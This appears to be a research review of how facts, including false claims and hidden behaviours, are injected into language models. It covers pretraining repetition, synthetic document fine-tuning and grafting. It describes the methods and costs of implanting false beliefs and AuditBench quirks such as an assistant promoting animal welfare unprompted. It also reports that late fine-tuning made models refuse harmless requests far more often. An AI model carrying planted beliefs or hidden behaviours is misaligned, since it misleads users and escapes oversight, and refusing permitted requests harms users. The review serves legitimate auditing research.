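In *How to inject knowledge efficiently?*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied how often facts were repeated in complete pretraining runs. They took 28,108 facts from Wikidata, such as the material of an object or the capital of a region, and removed from a web corpus the passages that contained all the words of any one of these facts. They then inserted each fact as a short sentence between 10 and 10,000 times and trained models of 137 million to 3 billion parameters on 58 billion tokens. Each test question had four options, and the model's answer was the option to which it assigned the highest probability.

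Accuracy rose with repetition, reached a peak and then fell, eventually below that of a model trained without the facts. Lv and colleagues call this memory collapse. Of five formulas they tried, the best fit was

P(F) = a·F^b·e^(−cF)

where P is accuracy, F is the number of times each fact appears, and a, b and c are fitted constants. The power term represents the benefit of repetition and the exponential term its harm. The slope is

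dP/dF = a·F^(b−1)·e^(−cF)·(b − cF)

which is zero at F = b/c, so this is the best number of repetitions for that model. Larger models reached their peak with fewer repetitions. To predict the peak for a model they had not trained, Lv and colleagues fitted a second formula:

F_best(C) = A/C^α + E

Here C is the training compute, estimated as 6 times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, and A, α and E are constants.

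Both formulas work only within limits. The first gives zero accuracy at zero repetitions, but random guessing on a four-option test scores 25%, so it can only describe the region near the peak. The second predicts that more compute always lowers the best number of repetitions. This matches the results for larger models, but when Lv and colleagues increased the corpus to 75 and then 100 billion tokens, the best number went up. The second formula can therefore describe only changes in model size at a fixed number of training tokens, and cannot predict the best number of repetitions when the same facts are used in a much longer run.

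Lv and colleagues attribute the higher peak in longer runs to forgetting between more widely spaced repetitions. They conclude that varied sentence templates make little difference except in very small models, but they tested this only at 100 repetitions per fact. Variety may matter more near the collapse point, as it did in Lee and colleagues' small-batch experiments. At 10,000 repetitions, the inserted sentences would make up about 5% of the corpus if each were ten tokens long. That is a modest share for a data source, so the harm at that level probably comes from repeating identical sentences so often.

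### Competing text and abrupt thresholds

The rest of the mixture also affects how much a model learns from the injected documents. In a later part of their *Physics of Language Models* series, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how many bits of factual knowledge a model could store. With no other text in training, models stored about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact and about 1 bit after 100.

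They then added seven tokens of "junk" text for every useful token. With 100 exposures to each useful fact, the model stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge as it did without the junk. Even with 1,000 exposures, it stored only about 77% as much as a model that had seen each fact 100 times without junk. When every useful document began with a special token, similar to a website's domain name, the model with 100 exposures stored half as much as it did without junk, rather than a twentieth. The token lets the model distinguish documents that are rich in knowledge from the rest.

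In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found that recall can jump abruptly as the share of knowledge-rich text in the mixture rises. They mixed biographies of invented people with ordinary web text and trained Pythia models on 32 billion tokens. With 320,000 people, a 70-million-parameter model recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 25% of the mixture or less, and began to improve steadily only above 30%. With 1.28 million people, a 410-million-parameter model had near-zero accuracy when the share was 30% and 80% accuracy when it was 40%. Accuracy also jumped when they kept the share fixed and increased model size.

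Longer training did not help much below the threshold. At a 20% share, the 70-million-parameter model still had near-zero accuracy after 512 billion tokens, which included each biography about 3,000 times. As the share fell, the number of steps needed to reach a given accuracy first grew in proportion to 1/r, where r is the share, and then at least exponentially.

Gu and colleagues explain the jump as a problem of limited capacity. A model with capacity M can use each additional bit to store an invented fact or to improve its predictions on web text. Let p be how often each fact appears within the biographies, and suppose that the loss on web text falls with capacity as C + A·M^(−α). An extra bit spent on the facts then lowers the total loss by r·p, while a bit spent on web text lowers it by (1 − r)·α·A·M^(−α−1). The model should start storing the facts only when the first amount is larger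 than the second. For a small share, this gives

r_thres ∝ 1 / (p·M^(α+1))

and a single fact has to appear in the whole mixture with a frequency of at least

f_thres ∝ 1 / M^(α+1)

The benefit of web text shrinks as the model grows, so larger models have room for rarer facts. In a test with biographies of different frequencies, the exponent relating model size to the rarity of learnable facts was 1.152, reasonably close to the 1.283 that the theory predicted from the loss on web text. These exponents imply that a model ten times as large can learn facts that are 14 to 19 times as rare.

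This allows a rough estimate of the model size needed to store claims from the 10,000 documents. At a 30% share, the 70-million-parameter model encountered each person about once every 107 million tokens. Extrapolating from that result with the measured exponent suggests that a model would need about half a billion parameters to store a claim that appears once per billion tokens, as when all 10,000 documents support one claim, and about 27 billion for a claim that appears once per 100 billion tokens. Starting from the 410-million-parameter result roughly doubles both estimates. A large production model might therefore have enough capacity to store either kind of claim, though this extends the law far beyond the tested range. The theory also assumes a fully trained model and ignores spacing and learning rate, so a model with enough capacity could still forget a claim between documents.

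For the same reason, teaching fewer facts may improve recall. Gu and colleagues found that a 410-million-parameter model recalled almost nothing about all 1.28 million people when biographies made up 30% or less of the training data. When they kept only 56.25% of the people, accuracy rose to 39.8%, because each remaining biography appeared more often. When they kept 62.5%, accuracy was near zero.

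They saw similar benefits when they continued training existing checkpoints on real Wikipedia biographies, which is closer to mid-training. At a 10% share, dropping half of the biographies quadrupled the number of facts the model learned. Adding short summaries of each person's name, birth date and occupation, equal to 30% of the original tokens, increased the number twentyfold with the total share still at 10%. Raising the share to 20% instead damaged the model's general abilities so much that they stopped the run after 20 billion tokens.

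### Domain data throughout pretraining

Most of these experiments measure recall of particular facts, but Baek, Maini and colleagues (2026) asked in *The Finetuner's Fallacy* when a developer should introduce a whole body of specialised text. They are from DatologyAI, which sells data curation and so has a commercial interest in showing that developers should plan their data before pretraining.

They used three datasets of about 300 million tokens each, covering symbolic music, chemistry and mathematical proofs. One group of models with 1 billion parameters was pretrained on 200 billion tokens of general text alone, while the other had one of the datasets mixed in from the start. The number of passes over a dataset of size |D| is

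E = T·δ / |D|

where T is the number of pretraining tokens and δ is the mixture share. A 5% share therefore meant about 33 passes, and some of the study's runs went up to 50. Both groups were then fine-tuned on the same specialised data for as long as the loss on held-out text kept falling, so the models without early exposure could take as many extra passes as they could use.

Models that saw the domain data early did better in all three domains. The table compares them with models of the same size that saw the data only in fine-tuning. The last column shows how much of the gap to a fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter model the early-exposure models closed.

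| Domain | Reduction in loss | Saving in pretraining tokens | Gap to the larger model closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 2.0% | 1.75× | 81% |
| Proofs | 1.5% | 1.56× | 133% |
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 1.40× | 23% |

Models with early exposure also forgot less of the general text during fine-tuning. Adding 10% or 20% replay data to the fine-tuning data did not remove their advantage. The reductions in loss were small, but accuracy rose by up to 6 percentage points on mathematics questions and up to 4 on music theory.

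Baek and colleagues think the general text around the specialised documents prevents overfitting. In fine-tuning on the music data alone, loss on held-out music began to rise after about five passes. At a 10% share of pretraining, it began to rise after 50 to 70 billion tokens, or 17 to 23 passes. They model the held-out loss as the training loss plus a growing gap between the two:

L_test(T, δ) = A·T^(b(δ)) + C(δ) + G(δ)·T^(g(δ))

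The exponent b is negative and g is positive, so the first term shrinks as training continues and the last one grows. A high share speeds up both changes. A 10% share worked best in short runs, but 2% overtook 5% at roughly 240 to 280 billion tokens. Lv and colleagues found the opposite trend, with the best number of repetitions growing faster than the corpus. But they tested recall of the inserted facts, while Baek and colleagues tested predictions on new documents from the same field.

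DatologyAI's post *The Finetuner's Fallacy* advises developers to introduce such data "as early in training as possible", but in long runs the study's own results on small datasets contradict this. Baek and colleagues added a 30-million-token subset of the music data at a 1% share during only the last 20 billion tokens of pretraining. This worked better than mixing it in from the start at any share they tried. One of those shares, 0.1%, also repeated the data about seven times, so excessive repetition cannot be the whole explanation. Early documents may have had less effect because the model had more time to forget them.

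Models overfit too much on a 3-million-token subset even with the late 1% mixture, which made about 67 passes over it. The 10,000 documents in the example total 5 million tokens, much closer to this subset than to the full datasets. Mixing in datasets this small from the start still helped in runs of 40 billion tokens, but from 120 billion tokens onwards the benefit shrank and sometimes turned negative. The study therefore gives little reason to prefer early exposure for the example documents in a long run. It also measured how well models predicted new music, whereas an injection experiment usually tests whether the model has learned the claims in the documents it saw.

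## How facts are injected into post-trained models

Researchers who want to teach a language model a false claim usually start from a post-trained model, because they can question it as soon as training ends, without repeating post-training. The standard method is synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF). *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) used SDF to implant 24 false claims, usually one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open post-trained model, and then tested how far the model relied on each claim.

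### Generating the documents and training on them

Slocum and colleagues adapted a pipeline that Anthropic researchers had published six months earlier. It starts with a "universe context", a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true. One claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, although the usual temperature is 350°F. The description gives background, reasons and likely consequences, and answers questions that the claim alone leaves open. For example, if the claim were that gravity follows an inverse cube law, the description would need to explain whether a year on Earth is still the same length.

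A language model then lists types of document in which the claim could appear, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, and suggests specific documents of each type. It writes them in full, then critiques and revises each one. For each claim, this produced 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or 20 million tokens in total, and cost roughly $80.

Before training, the team put a short tag at the start of each document and mixed in 40,000 ordinary web documents. The loss ignores the tag itself, so the model learns what tends to follow the tag without learning to write it. Training used the next-token loss and a LoRA adapter. If W is one of the model's weight matrices, with d rows and k columns, the adapter changes it to

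W′ = W + BA

up to a constant scaling factor. B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and training changes only A and B. The main runs used a rank r of 64. For a square matrix with 8,192 rows, that means training about 1 million numbers instead of 67 million. An adapter of rank 1 did much worse after one pass through the documents but recovered strong performance after ten, so a very small update can implant a claim if training lasts longer.

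### Testing for belief

A model that repeats a claim when asked about it may have learned only a stock answer. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, a partial replication of the earlier Anthropic work, identifies measurement as the core problem, because models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than a single belief that a researcher can look up. Slocum and colleagues therefore combined several kinds of test. In the behavioural tests, another model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the true one, and the team discarded ambiguous answers.

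Some tests checked whether the model used the claim when the prompt didn't mention it. For the cake claim, the team asked the model for smart-oven software, safety rules for commercial bakeries and an estimate of a bakery's equipment maintenance budget. A model that relied on the false temperature would set the oven too hot and might expect ovens to wear out sooner.

In other tests, the team challenged the claim. They told the model that its recent training had included something false and told it to reason from first principles. They also asked it to find errors in text that supported the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim over four turns.

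The team also trained probes to detect whether the model's activations represented a statement as true. Each probe computes

p = σ(w·h + b)

where h is the vector of activations at the last token, w and b are fitted on statements whose truth is known, and σ converts the result to a probability. A standard probe, fitted on general knowledge, may rate an implanted claim as true simply because it has never seen an implanted claim. The team therefore built a harder, adversarial test on Llama 3.1 8B. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in one model, added 20 topics that they had not implanted, and fitted each probe on 59 of the 60 before testing it on the remaining one.

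### Which claims took hold

SDF worked for most claims, but the results depended strongly on how plausible the claim was to begin with.

| Type of claim | Example | Behaviour after SDF | Adversarial probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data end | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Fitted the claim, but often did so before training | Missed all the false claims |
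| Earlier event | Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Mostly fitted the claim, even under challenge | Missed three of five |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Mostly fitted the claim, even under challenge | Generally detected the falsehood |
| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Less consistent, and weaker under scrutiny | Generally detected the falsehood |

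The model trained on the false gravity claim used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but correctly identified the law as false when Slocum and colleagues asked it to critique a text that stated it. For the less extreme claims, they tested four ways of lengthening the reasoning of a version of Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, to as many as about 1,200 tokens before it answered. None reliably weakened the implanted claims.

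The paper also tested two methods that need less compute than synthetic document finetuning (SDF). AlphaEdit, which edits specific associations in the weights, mostly failed to change how the model handled related tasks. A persuasive system prompt changed behaviour on related tasks about as well as SDF, but the model often abandoned the claim when challenged. Prompted claims also passed the standard probes, so passing them is weak evidence of a lasting change.

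The adversarial probes are more demanding, but they may detect something other than disbelief. The synthetic documents contain more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does, and a probe could recognise implanted claims by traces of that style. The tests also compare claims implanted after post-training with facts learned in pretraining. No version of the experiment puts the same false claims in pretraining, so it is unclear whether the detected claims would have looked more like ordinary knowledge if the model had learned them earlier.

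Before training, Slocum and colleagues gave the model multiple-choice questions and recorded the log probability of the false option. This explained nearly 60% of the variance in most belief scores and was a better predictor than the model's own rating of each claim's plausibility.

### What the documents need to contain

To find out what made the documents effective, the team started with poor ones. These contradicted the universe context in places, supported the claim only vaguely and showed obvious signs of machine generation, such as unfilled placeholders for names. Claude then revised them to improve one feature at a time. Belief rose substantially when the documents were made consistent with the universe context or more direct in their support, but much less when they were made more realistic.

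The apparent credibility of the source made little difference either, as belief was about the same whether the documents named well-known institutions, invented ones or none. Replacing technical terms with everyday language lowered some scores, but it also made many documents more generic.

When the total was held at 40,000 documents, using more prompts to generate them had little effect on the model's answers to direct questions but greatly improved its use of the claim in harder tests of causal reasoning and estimation. Lee and colleagues found a similar benefit from auxiliary views, which also present the same content in different forms.

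Models typically began to adopt a claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens. They also adopted the more plausible claims when trained repeatedly on a smaller set of documents for the same number of steps. For one egregious claim, though, cutting the set from 40,000 documents to 2,000 lowered belief on open-ended questions from 80% to 50%.

These findings may not transfer directly to pretraining. If the false documents were spread through a pretraining corpus, documents giving the normal cake temperature would keep appearing between and after them. How often the rest of the corpus contradicts the false documents could then matter more than how consistent they are with each other.

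### Claims that come up in the wrong context

SDF also makes a model more likely to mention the implanted subject when it is barely relevant. For example, a model trained on a claim about the approval of Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, could bring up the drug when asked a general question about careers in healthcare policy. Models trained only on synthetic documents could sometimes also identify the subject of their recent fine-tuning.

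The tag and the web documents are meant to reduce unwanted mentions of the subject. The tag can teach the model to expect the subject only after the tag. Together, the tag and the web documents removed most of the unwanted mentions with little loss of belief, although the trained models still mentioned the subject somewhat more than the original did. Training on fewer documents also reduced mentions but lowered belief more.

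In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) report that fine-tuning on narrow data generally creates strong biases in a model's activations, which researchers can use to work out what the fine-tuning was about. Slocum and colleagues found such traces even when the model was processing unrelated web text. Mixing more web text into the training data reduced the traces while preserving the model's belief in the injected facts. Injected documents usually make up a far smaller share of a mid-training mixture than of a synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) run, so the traces should be weaker after mid-training, but these experiments did not include a mid-training run.

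### Fine-tuning on questions and answers

Many earlier attempts to teach models new facts used questions and answers. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested a common worry that such training teaches a model to make things up. They trained the base version of Google's PaLM 2-S on real facts. To find out what the model already knew, they asked each question with ten different sets of worked examples and collected 17 answers each time. They counted a fact as unknown only if all 170 answers were wrong.

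They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. It learned the unknown facts much more slowly. After the 5 to 10 passes that gave the best results on held-out questions, it had learned most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones, and removing the unknown facts made almost no difference. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and its accuracy on other questions had fallen. A linear formula summarises the pattern:

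accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3·K − 8.3·U

K and U are the fractions of the training set made up of known and unknown facts that the model has learned. If half of the facts are known and half unknown, the formula gives an accuracy of 40.6% when the model has learned all the known facts and none of the unknown ones. Accuracy falls to 36.4% when it has learned the unknown facts too.

The damage was more severe when every training fact was unknown. On questions that the original model had reliably answered, accuracy fell from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes. Gekhman and colleagues concluded that models acquire most of their factual knowledge in pretraining, while fine-tuning mainly teaches them to use it. But they never taught the same facts in both stages, and they tested only one model, on short answers. The harm also appeared mostly after many passes, so one pass over varied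 documents may not have the same effect.

Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025) compared training formats directly in *From Style to Facts*. They first fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Pro on 259 Wikipedia articles about weather and sport in 2024, a period after the model's training data ended. After 40 passes through the articles, the model correctly answered only 11% of questions about them.

To find out why, they trained nearly 700 versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash on facts about real entities, invented entities and personas for the model to adopt. They presented the facts as questions and answers, longer conversations, role-play, reasoning problems or encyclopedia-style articles, with about 10,000 characters of text for each fact. Training on questions and answers worked best on most tests. It beat training on articles even when the test was to fill in a blank in an article, while training on articles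 did little to help models answer direct questions. But on reasoning problems, only training on similar problems helped much, and accuracy was still low. Numbers were harder to learn than categories. Accuracy also fell as the number of facts rose from 20 to 4,000, even though the amount of text rose in proportion.

The amount of text may explain why articles gave poor results while SDF succeeded. Ten thousand characters is about 2,500 tokens, so Slocum and colleagues used roughly 8,000 times as much distinct text for each claim, and their models began to adopt claims only after a million tokens or more. They also trained some models on synthetic conversations, which worked as well as documents when the loss included both the user's and the assistant's words, but less well when it included only the assistant's. The advantage of questions and answers may therefore be largest when there is little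 text.

Zhao and colleagues say their experiments give no direct insight into pretraining, and they expect different trends when fine-tuning is large enough to resemble continued pretraining. Allen-Zhu and Li found that question-answer pairs helped in pretraining, but the pairs helped the model use facts from biographies of people the pairs were not about.

### Combining injected facts with older knowledge

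An injected fact can differ from an ordinary one even when the model recalls it perfectly. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) tested whether models could combine two facts without writing out the intermediate step. The researchers invented 693 sets of facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". The two-hop question for this example is where Russ's spouse was born.

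Four post-trained models, including Llama 3 8B Instruct and GPT-4o, were fine-tuned on questions and answers about all the individual facts, with 30 wordings for each fact. For 450 of the 693 sets of facts, training also included the two-hop question, which requires combining the facts in the set, so that the models could learn how to combine facts. The models were then tested on the other 243 sets. They recalled the individual facts and could mostly answer the two-hop questions when allowed to reason step by step, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

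One possible explanation is that the models stored the facts in the wrong layers. A transformer runs its layers in sequence, so it has to look up Russ's spouse before it reaches the layer that stores the spouse's birthplace. Balesni and colleagues trained the facts about spouses into earlier layers and the facts about birthplaces into later ones, but accuracy did not improve. Adding a training signal that rewarded the model for representing the spouse's name internally did not help either.

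They had more success when both facts appeared in the same training document, and when only one of them was new. To test the second case, they taught Llama facts that linked invented people to real things, such as a person's favourite programming language. They then asked two-hop questions that combined a new fact with an existing one, such as who created that person's favourite language. Llama recalled more than 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the existing ones, but answered only about 20% of the two-hop questions without writing out its reasoning. If it had always combined the facts it knew, it would have answered closer to 65%.

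A researcher who tested only pairs of injected facts might have wrongly concluded that language models cannot do this kind of reasoning. Injected facts are clearly poor stand-ins for pretrained ones here, but this does not establish that the training stage is the cause. The real programming languages appeared in many pretraining documents, while the invented spouses appeared in only a few kinds of sentence. Balesni and colleagues suggest that a model may represent a name differently as the answer to one question than as the starting point for another. Seeing the name in many contexts could connect the two representations. A researcher could separate the effect of familiarity from that of training stage by teaching a model two new facts that share a familiar real entity, or by giving invented entities equally varied coverage in pretraining.

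Balesni and colleagues also give a reason to expect some similarity between training stages. Models that learn "A is B" often fail to answer questions that require "B is A". Researchers have found this "reversal curse" for facts learned from natural pretraining data, synthetic pretraining data and fine-tuning.

The two-hop failure is compatible with the evidence that SDF models use implanted claims in new contexts. The SDF claims mostly concern familiar things such as cakes and gravity, the documents often state a claim's consequences along with the claim, and the models can write out their reasoning, all of which should make the claims easier to use. An experiment with isolated facts about invented people could therefore underestimate what a model would learn from a well-developed set of documents.

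### Which checkpoint to start from

One objection to most of this work is that it trains the model on the documents after post-training, which is an unnatural order. If the aim is to learn the effect of including the documents in pretraining or mid-training, a closer approximation is to train a base model on them, mixed with general text, and then post-train it. The model would then learn the claim before it learned to be an assistant, as it does with everything else in its pretraining data.

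Injecting a claim into a post-trained model does not test whether the claim would survive post-training. Training on documents without any chat format may also weaken habits the model learned in post-training, such as ending a response at the right point. This disruption could cause some of the effects attributed to the claim, including reality drift, in which a model comes to treat unrelated invented entities as real, and a loss of preference coherence.

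The usual objection to injecting facts before post-training is that, although this order is better, it takes too much compute. Supervised fine-tuning of the K2-Horizon flagship used about 16,500 times as many tokens as the synthetic documents for one SDF claim. A researcher comparing several versions of the documents would have to repeat post-training for each. For many models, only the developer has the full post-training data and methods. An outsider who used a public instruction dataset instead would get a different assistant, and couldn't attribute every difference from the official one to the injected documents.

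A fairly simple way to solve that last problem is to apply the same public post-training to two copies of the base model, one trained on the injected documents and one not, and compare them with each other instead of with the official assistant. Fully open models make this easier, and a small post-training run may be enough for a first test. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) already use this order in *Model Spec Midtraining*, where they train on documents about a model's intended values between pretraining and alignment fine-tuning.

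Lower cost is a good reason to develop and compare sets of documents on a post-trained model, but it doesn't show that adding them before or after post-training gives the same results. If the difference were small, researchers could keep adding documents after post-training with more confidence. A large difference would justify running post-training after the documents are added, at least in the final experiment.

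## The same documents trained in before and after post-training

Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, trained a base model on a set of synthetic documents before post-training, trained a post-trained model on the same documents, and compared the results. They also tested grafting, which trains the base model on the documents but takes less compute because it does not repeat post-training afterwards.

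Most of the documents came from AuditBench, a collection of models that researchers gave hidden behaviours in order to test ways of finding them. The documents describe the behaviour of PRISM-4, an invented assistant from an invented company called Nexus Research. In one set, the assistant promotes animal welfare when nobody has raised the subject. Training on these documents can make a model both believe that PRISM-4 exists and behave more like it.

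### How grafting works

Let θ_base be the weights of the base model, and let P(θ) be the change that post-training makes when it starts from weights θ. The ordinary assistant is then θ_post = θ_base + P(θ_base). Training the base model on the documents adds an update Δ, and true mid-training continues with post-training from there:

θ_mid = θ_base + Δ + P(θ_base + Δ)

Grafting reuses the old post-training change:

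θ_graft = θ_post + Δ = θ_base + Δ + P(θ_base)

Let Δ be the change in weights from training the base model, θ_base, on the documents, and let P(θ) be the change that post-training makes to weights θ. Training on the documents before post-training gives θ_base + Δ + P(θ_base + Δ). A graft instead adds Δ to the post-trained model, which gives θ_base + P(θ_base) + Δ. The two results differ by P(θ_base + Δ) − P(θ_base), which is zero only if post-training changes the weights in the same way with or without the documents. For example, if post-training would have weakened the new behaviour, the graft would not show this.

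SDF on a post-trained model (late SDF) starts from θ_post and learns a different update, Δ′. Neither late SDF nor a graft is followed by further post-training, so comparing them isolates the effect of where the update was learned. True mid-training is followed by post-training, so comparing it with either one also includes the effect of that post-training.

### Reality drift and preference coherence

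To measure reality drift, Nutter and colleagues asked the model whether various things exist, in questions such as whether Orrenhaus Labs is real or fictional. They compared the probabilities of the two possible answers, adjusted for length:

b(e) = p_real / (p_real + p_fictional)

They averaged this score over seven phrasings and several system prompts. The test covered 50 real entities, such as penicillin, 49 from well-known fiction, such as Harry Potter, and 47 that the team had made up, such as Orrenhaus Labs. Separation is the average score for real entities minus the average for made-up ones, and reality drift is how much training reduces that separation. Late SDF reduced the official Qwen3-14B assistant's separation from 87 points to 31, a drift of 56 points.

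For most phrasings, the two answers together typically received less than 5% of the model's probability, so the score could have depended on answers the model would rarely give. Nutter and colleagues therefore had the models write replies, which another model judged. The two methods agreed closely across conditions (a correlation of 0.97) but differed on famous fiction. After late SDF, Qwen's average belief in fictional entities was 53% by the probability measure and 30% in written replies. For made-up entities, it was about 60% by both. The model does become more likely to treat unfamiliar names as real, but the probability measure exaggerates this effect for famous fiction such as Harry Potter.

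Preference coherence is a separate measure. The team asked the model to choose between pairs drawn from 500 items and fitted a model in which each item has an average utility μ and a spread σ. The probability of preferring x to y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The coherence score is the average of |2P − 1| over all pairs. A pair the model decides the same way 90% of the time contributes 0.8, and one it decides at random contributes nothing. A model that changes its choice when the items swap places also scores low.

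Tan, Bostock and colleagues (2026) proposed this score as a sign of damage in *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, an informal note on two to three weeks of exploratory work. A commenter objected that the models were still about as good at being assistants as before, and that their intended quirks were just too prominent for a realistic test. The score also cannot distinguish a damaged model from one that has become indifferent between many of the items. A fall in coherence is therefore a reason to check for damage, and is stronger evidence of it when capabilities fall too.

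### Mid-training, late SDF and grafting on Qwen3-14B

The main comparison used the animal-welfare documents. Nutter and colleagues mixed about 40,000 documents (13.6 million tokens) with an equal amount of educational web text and trained all the weights of the Qwen3-14B base model on the mixture. They could not reproduce Qwen's official post-training, so they then instruction-tuned the model themselves on 200,000 examples of chat, science and software engineering. A control model received the same amount of mid-training, all on web text, followed by the same instruction tuning.

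For late SDF, they trained the finished control model on the animal-welfare documents. For the graft, they took the difference between the two mid-trained checkpoints before instruction tuning and added it to the finished control:

θ_graft = θ_control + (θ_documents − θ_web)

The subtraction removes most of what the model learned from the web text. A judge model scored behaviour by answering six yes-or-no questions about each model's responses to 200 prompts. The results below are out of 100.

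| Measure | Control | True mid-training | Late SDF | Graft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in PRISM-4 and Nexus Research | 53 | 94–95 | 94–95 | 94–95 |
| Expressed behaviour | 29 | 46 | 66 | 72 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 82 | 92 | 3 | 65 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 75 | 74 | 54 | 64 |
| Preference coherence | 18 | 16 | 11 | 14 |
| Harmless requests refused | 5 | 7 | 47 | 32 |

Belief in made-up entities rose to 61% with late SDF and 50% with the graft, but in the mid-trained model it was only 5 points above the control. True mid-training therefore installed the new belief with almost no reality drift.

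The belief took hold regardless of the training stage, which supports using late SDF to test whether a set of documents can teach a model something. But the measure is narrow, since it covers only one company and one assistant under five names. All three results are also near the maximum, so a difference in how firmly the models hold the belief would not show up.

The strength of the behaviour did depend on the stage. Mid-training raised the score by 17 points over the control, late SDF by 37 and the graft by 44. A researcher who used late SDF to predict the effect of mid-training would have overestimated it by a factor of more than two, and using the graft would have given an even larger overestimate. Mid-training probably had a smaller effect because the model then went through about 219 million tokens of instruction tuning, 16 times as many as the documents contained. Production post-training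 is much larger and might weaken the behaviour further.

Side effects did not carry over either, although the table probably overstates the difference. In the team's sweep, the collapse in mathematics depended heavily on the learning rate used for late SDF.

| Learning rate for late SDF | Expressed behaviour | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000002 | 57 | 87 |
| 0.000005 | 54 | 60 |
| 0.000007 | 56 | 13 |
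| 0.00001 (main setting, two seeds) | 63 and 69 | 2 and 4 |

Lower rates prevented the damage but weakened the behaviour relative to the main setting, as Nutter and colleagues conclude. Even at the lowest rate, however, the behaviour was stronger than in the mid-trained model, and mathematics was better than in the control. Late SDF therefore does not have to destroy a model's ability to do arithmetic. The sweep measured only behaviour and mathematics, so it does not show whether a lower rate also prevents reality drift.

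The conditions also differed in replay data, since mid-training mixed the documents half and half with web text while late SDF used the documents alone. Part of the damage may therefore come from the missing web text rather than the order of training. A late SDF run with the same mixture would test this.

The preference results are weak evidence because the control model had little coherence to lose. Its coherence score was 18, compared with 65 for the official Qwen3-14B assistant. It also followed precise instructions much less reliably, scoring 45 on IFEval compared with the official assistant's 82. Two hundred thousand examples were evidently not enough to produce a typical modern assistant, and a more thoroughly trained one might respond differently to the same documents. Nutter and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and call for repeating the experiment with larger post-training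 that includes RL.

The experiment also approximates pretraining poorly. The documents made up half of a 27-million-token mixture used after pretraining, at a constant learning rate. K2-Horizon's mid-training was about 70,000 times as long. Only one behaviour went through true mid-training here, so nobody knows whether the ratio between the three behaviour scores is typical.

### Late SDF and grafts on official assistants

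Nutter and colleagues had no truly mid-trained version of the official assistants, so they compared only late SDF and grafting on these models. For Qwen3-14B and Llama 3.3 70B, they averaged the results over four AuditBench behaviours. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters and uses 13 billion for each token, they trained only the animal-welfare behaviour, once with each method.

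| Model | Version | Belief in target entities | Expressed behaviour | Separation of real and made-up | Preference coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Original | 25.1 | 24.5 | 87.4 | 65.3 |
| | Late SDF | 95.1 | 60.9 | 31.4 | 33.4 |
| | Graft | 98.1 | 53.6 | 69.7 | 44.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Original | 38.5 | 27.2 | 78.0 | 84.8 |
| | Late SDF | 94.8 | 74.6 | 22.6 | 41.6 |
| | Graft | 97.8 | 42.5 | 66.1 | 73.3 |
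| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Original | 12.6 | 39.2 | 83.8 | 67.7 |
| | Late SDF | 73.3 | 50.3 | 77.0 | 56.8 |
| | Graft | 75.8 | 54.3 | 79.5 | 63.4 |

In all three models, the graft installed the belief at least as strongly as late SDF and did less damage. Probes of the activations in Qwen and Llama also showed a larger gap between real and made-up entities in the grafted models. In Qwen, though, the probes suggest that the gap had narrowed mainly because real entities looked less real, rather than because made-up ones looked more real.

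Both methods did much less harm on DeepSeek than on the smaller models. DeepSeek's size or extensive RL could explain this, but the belief and the behaviour were also weaker. Nutter and colleagues suspect this is because they had not tuned the training settings for so large a model. Grafting's 2.5-point advantage in separation is weak evidence that it is better at this scale, because it comes from one seed and one behaviour. Their earlier trials found that the adapter had to cover DeepSeek's expert layers, the feed-forward parts that switch on for different tokens, for the model to believe that PRISM-4 exists and not just act like it.

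In the Llama experiment, the graft may have done less damage than late SDF only because it changed the model less. It raised the behaviour score by 15 points, while late SDF raised it by 47. Nutter and colleagues controlled for this in an experiment on false facts, such as the claim that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. They used a published set of documents for each of five claims and again compared late SDF with grafting on Qwen3-14B. Late SDF had produced the stronger belief by the end of training, so they went back to the first saved checkpoint at which the late SDF model matched the graft on open-ended questions, between a quarter and three eighths of the way through training.

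| Qwen3-14B version | Belief in the false claims | Separation of real and made-up | Preference coherence | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.8 | 87.3 | 65.3 | 78.9 |
| Late SDF, full run | 92.8 | 67.4 | 30.6 | 63.6 |
| Late SDF, matched checkpoint | 84.2 | 60.3 | 33.1 | 66.3 |
| Graft | 81.8 | 80.5 | 60.1 | 78.1 |

At nearly equal belief in the claims, the graft kept almost all of the model's capability and most of its preference coherence. This is the strongest evidence that the damage is smaller because the model learns the update before post-training. The late SDF data were half synthetic documents, a quarter general text and a quarter instruction examples, so including some replay data did not prevent the harm. The comparison does not show how a mid-trained model would have done, and nobody post-trained the models after they had learned the claims.

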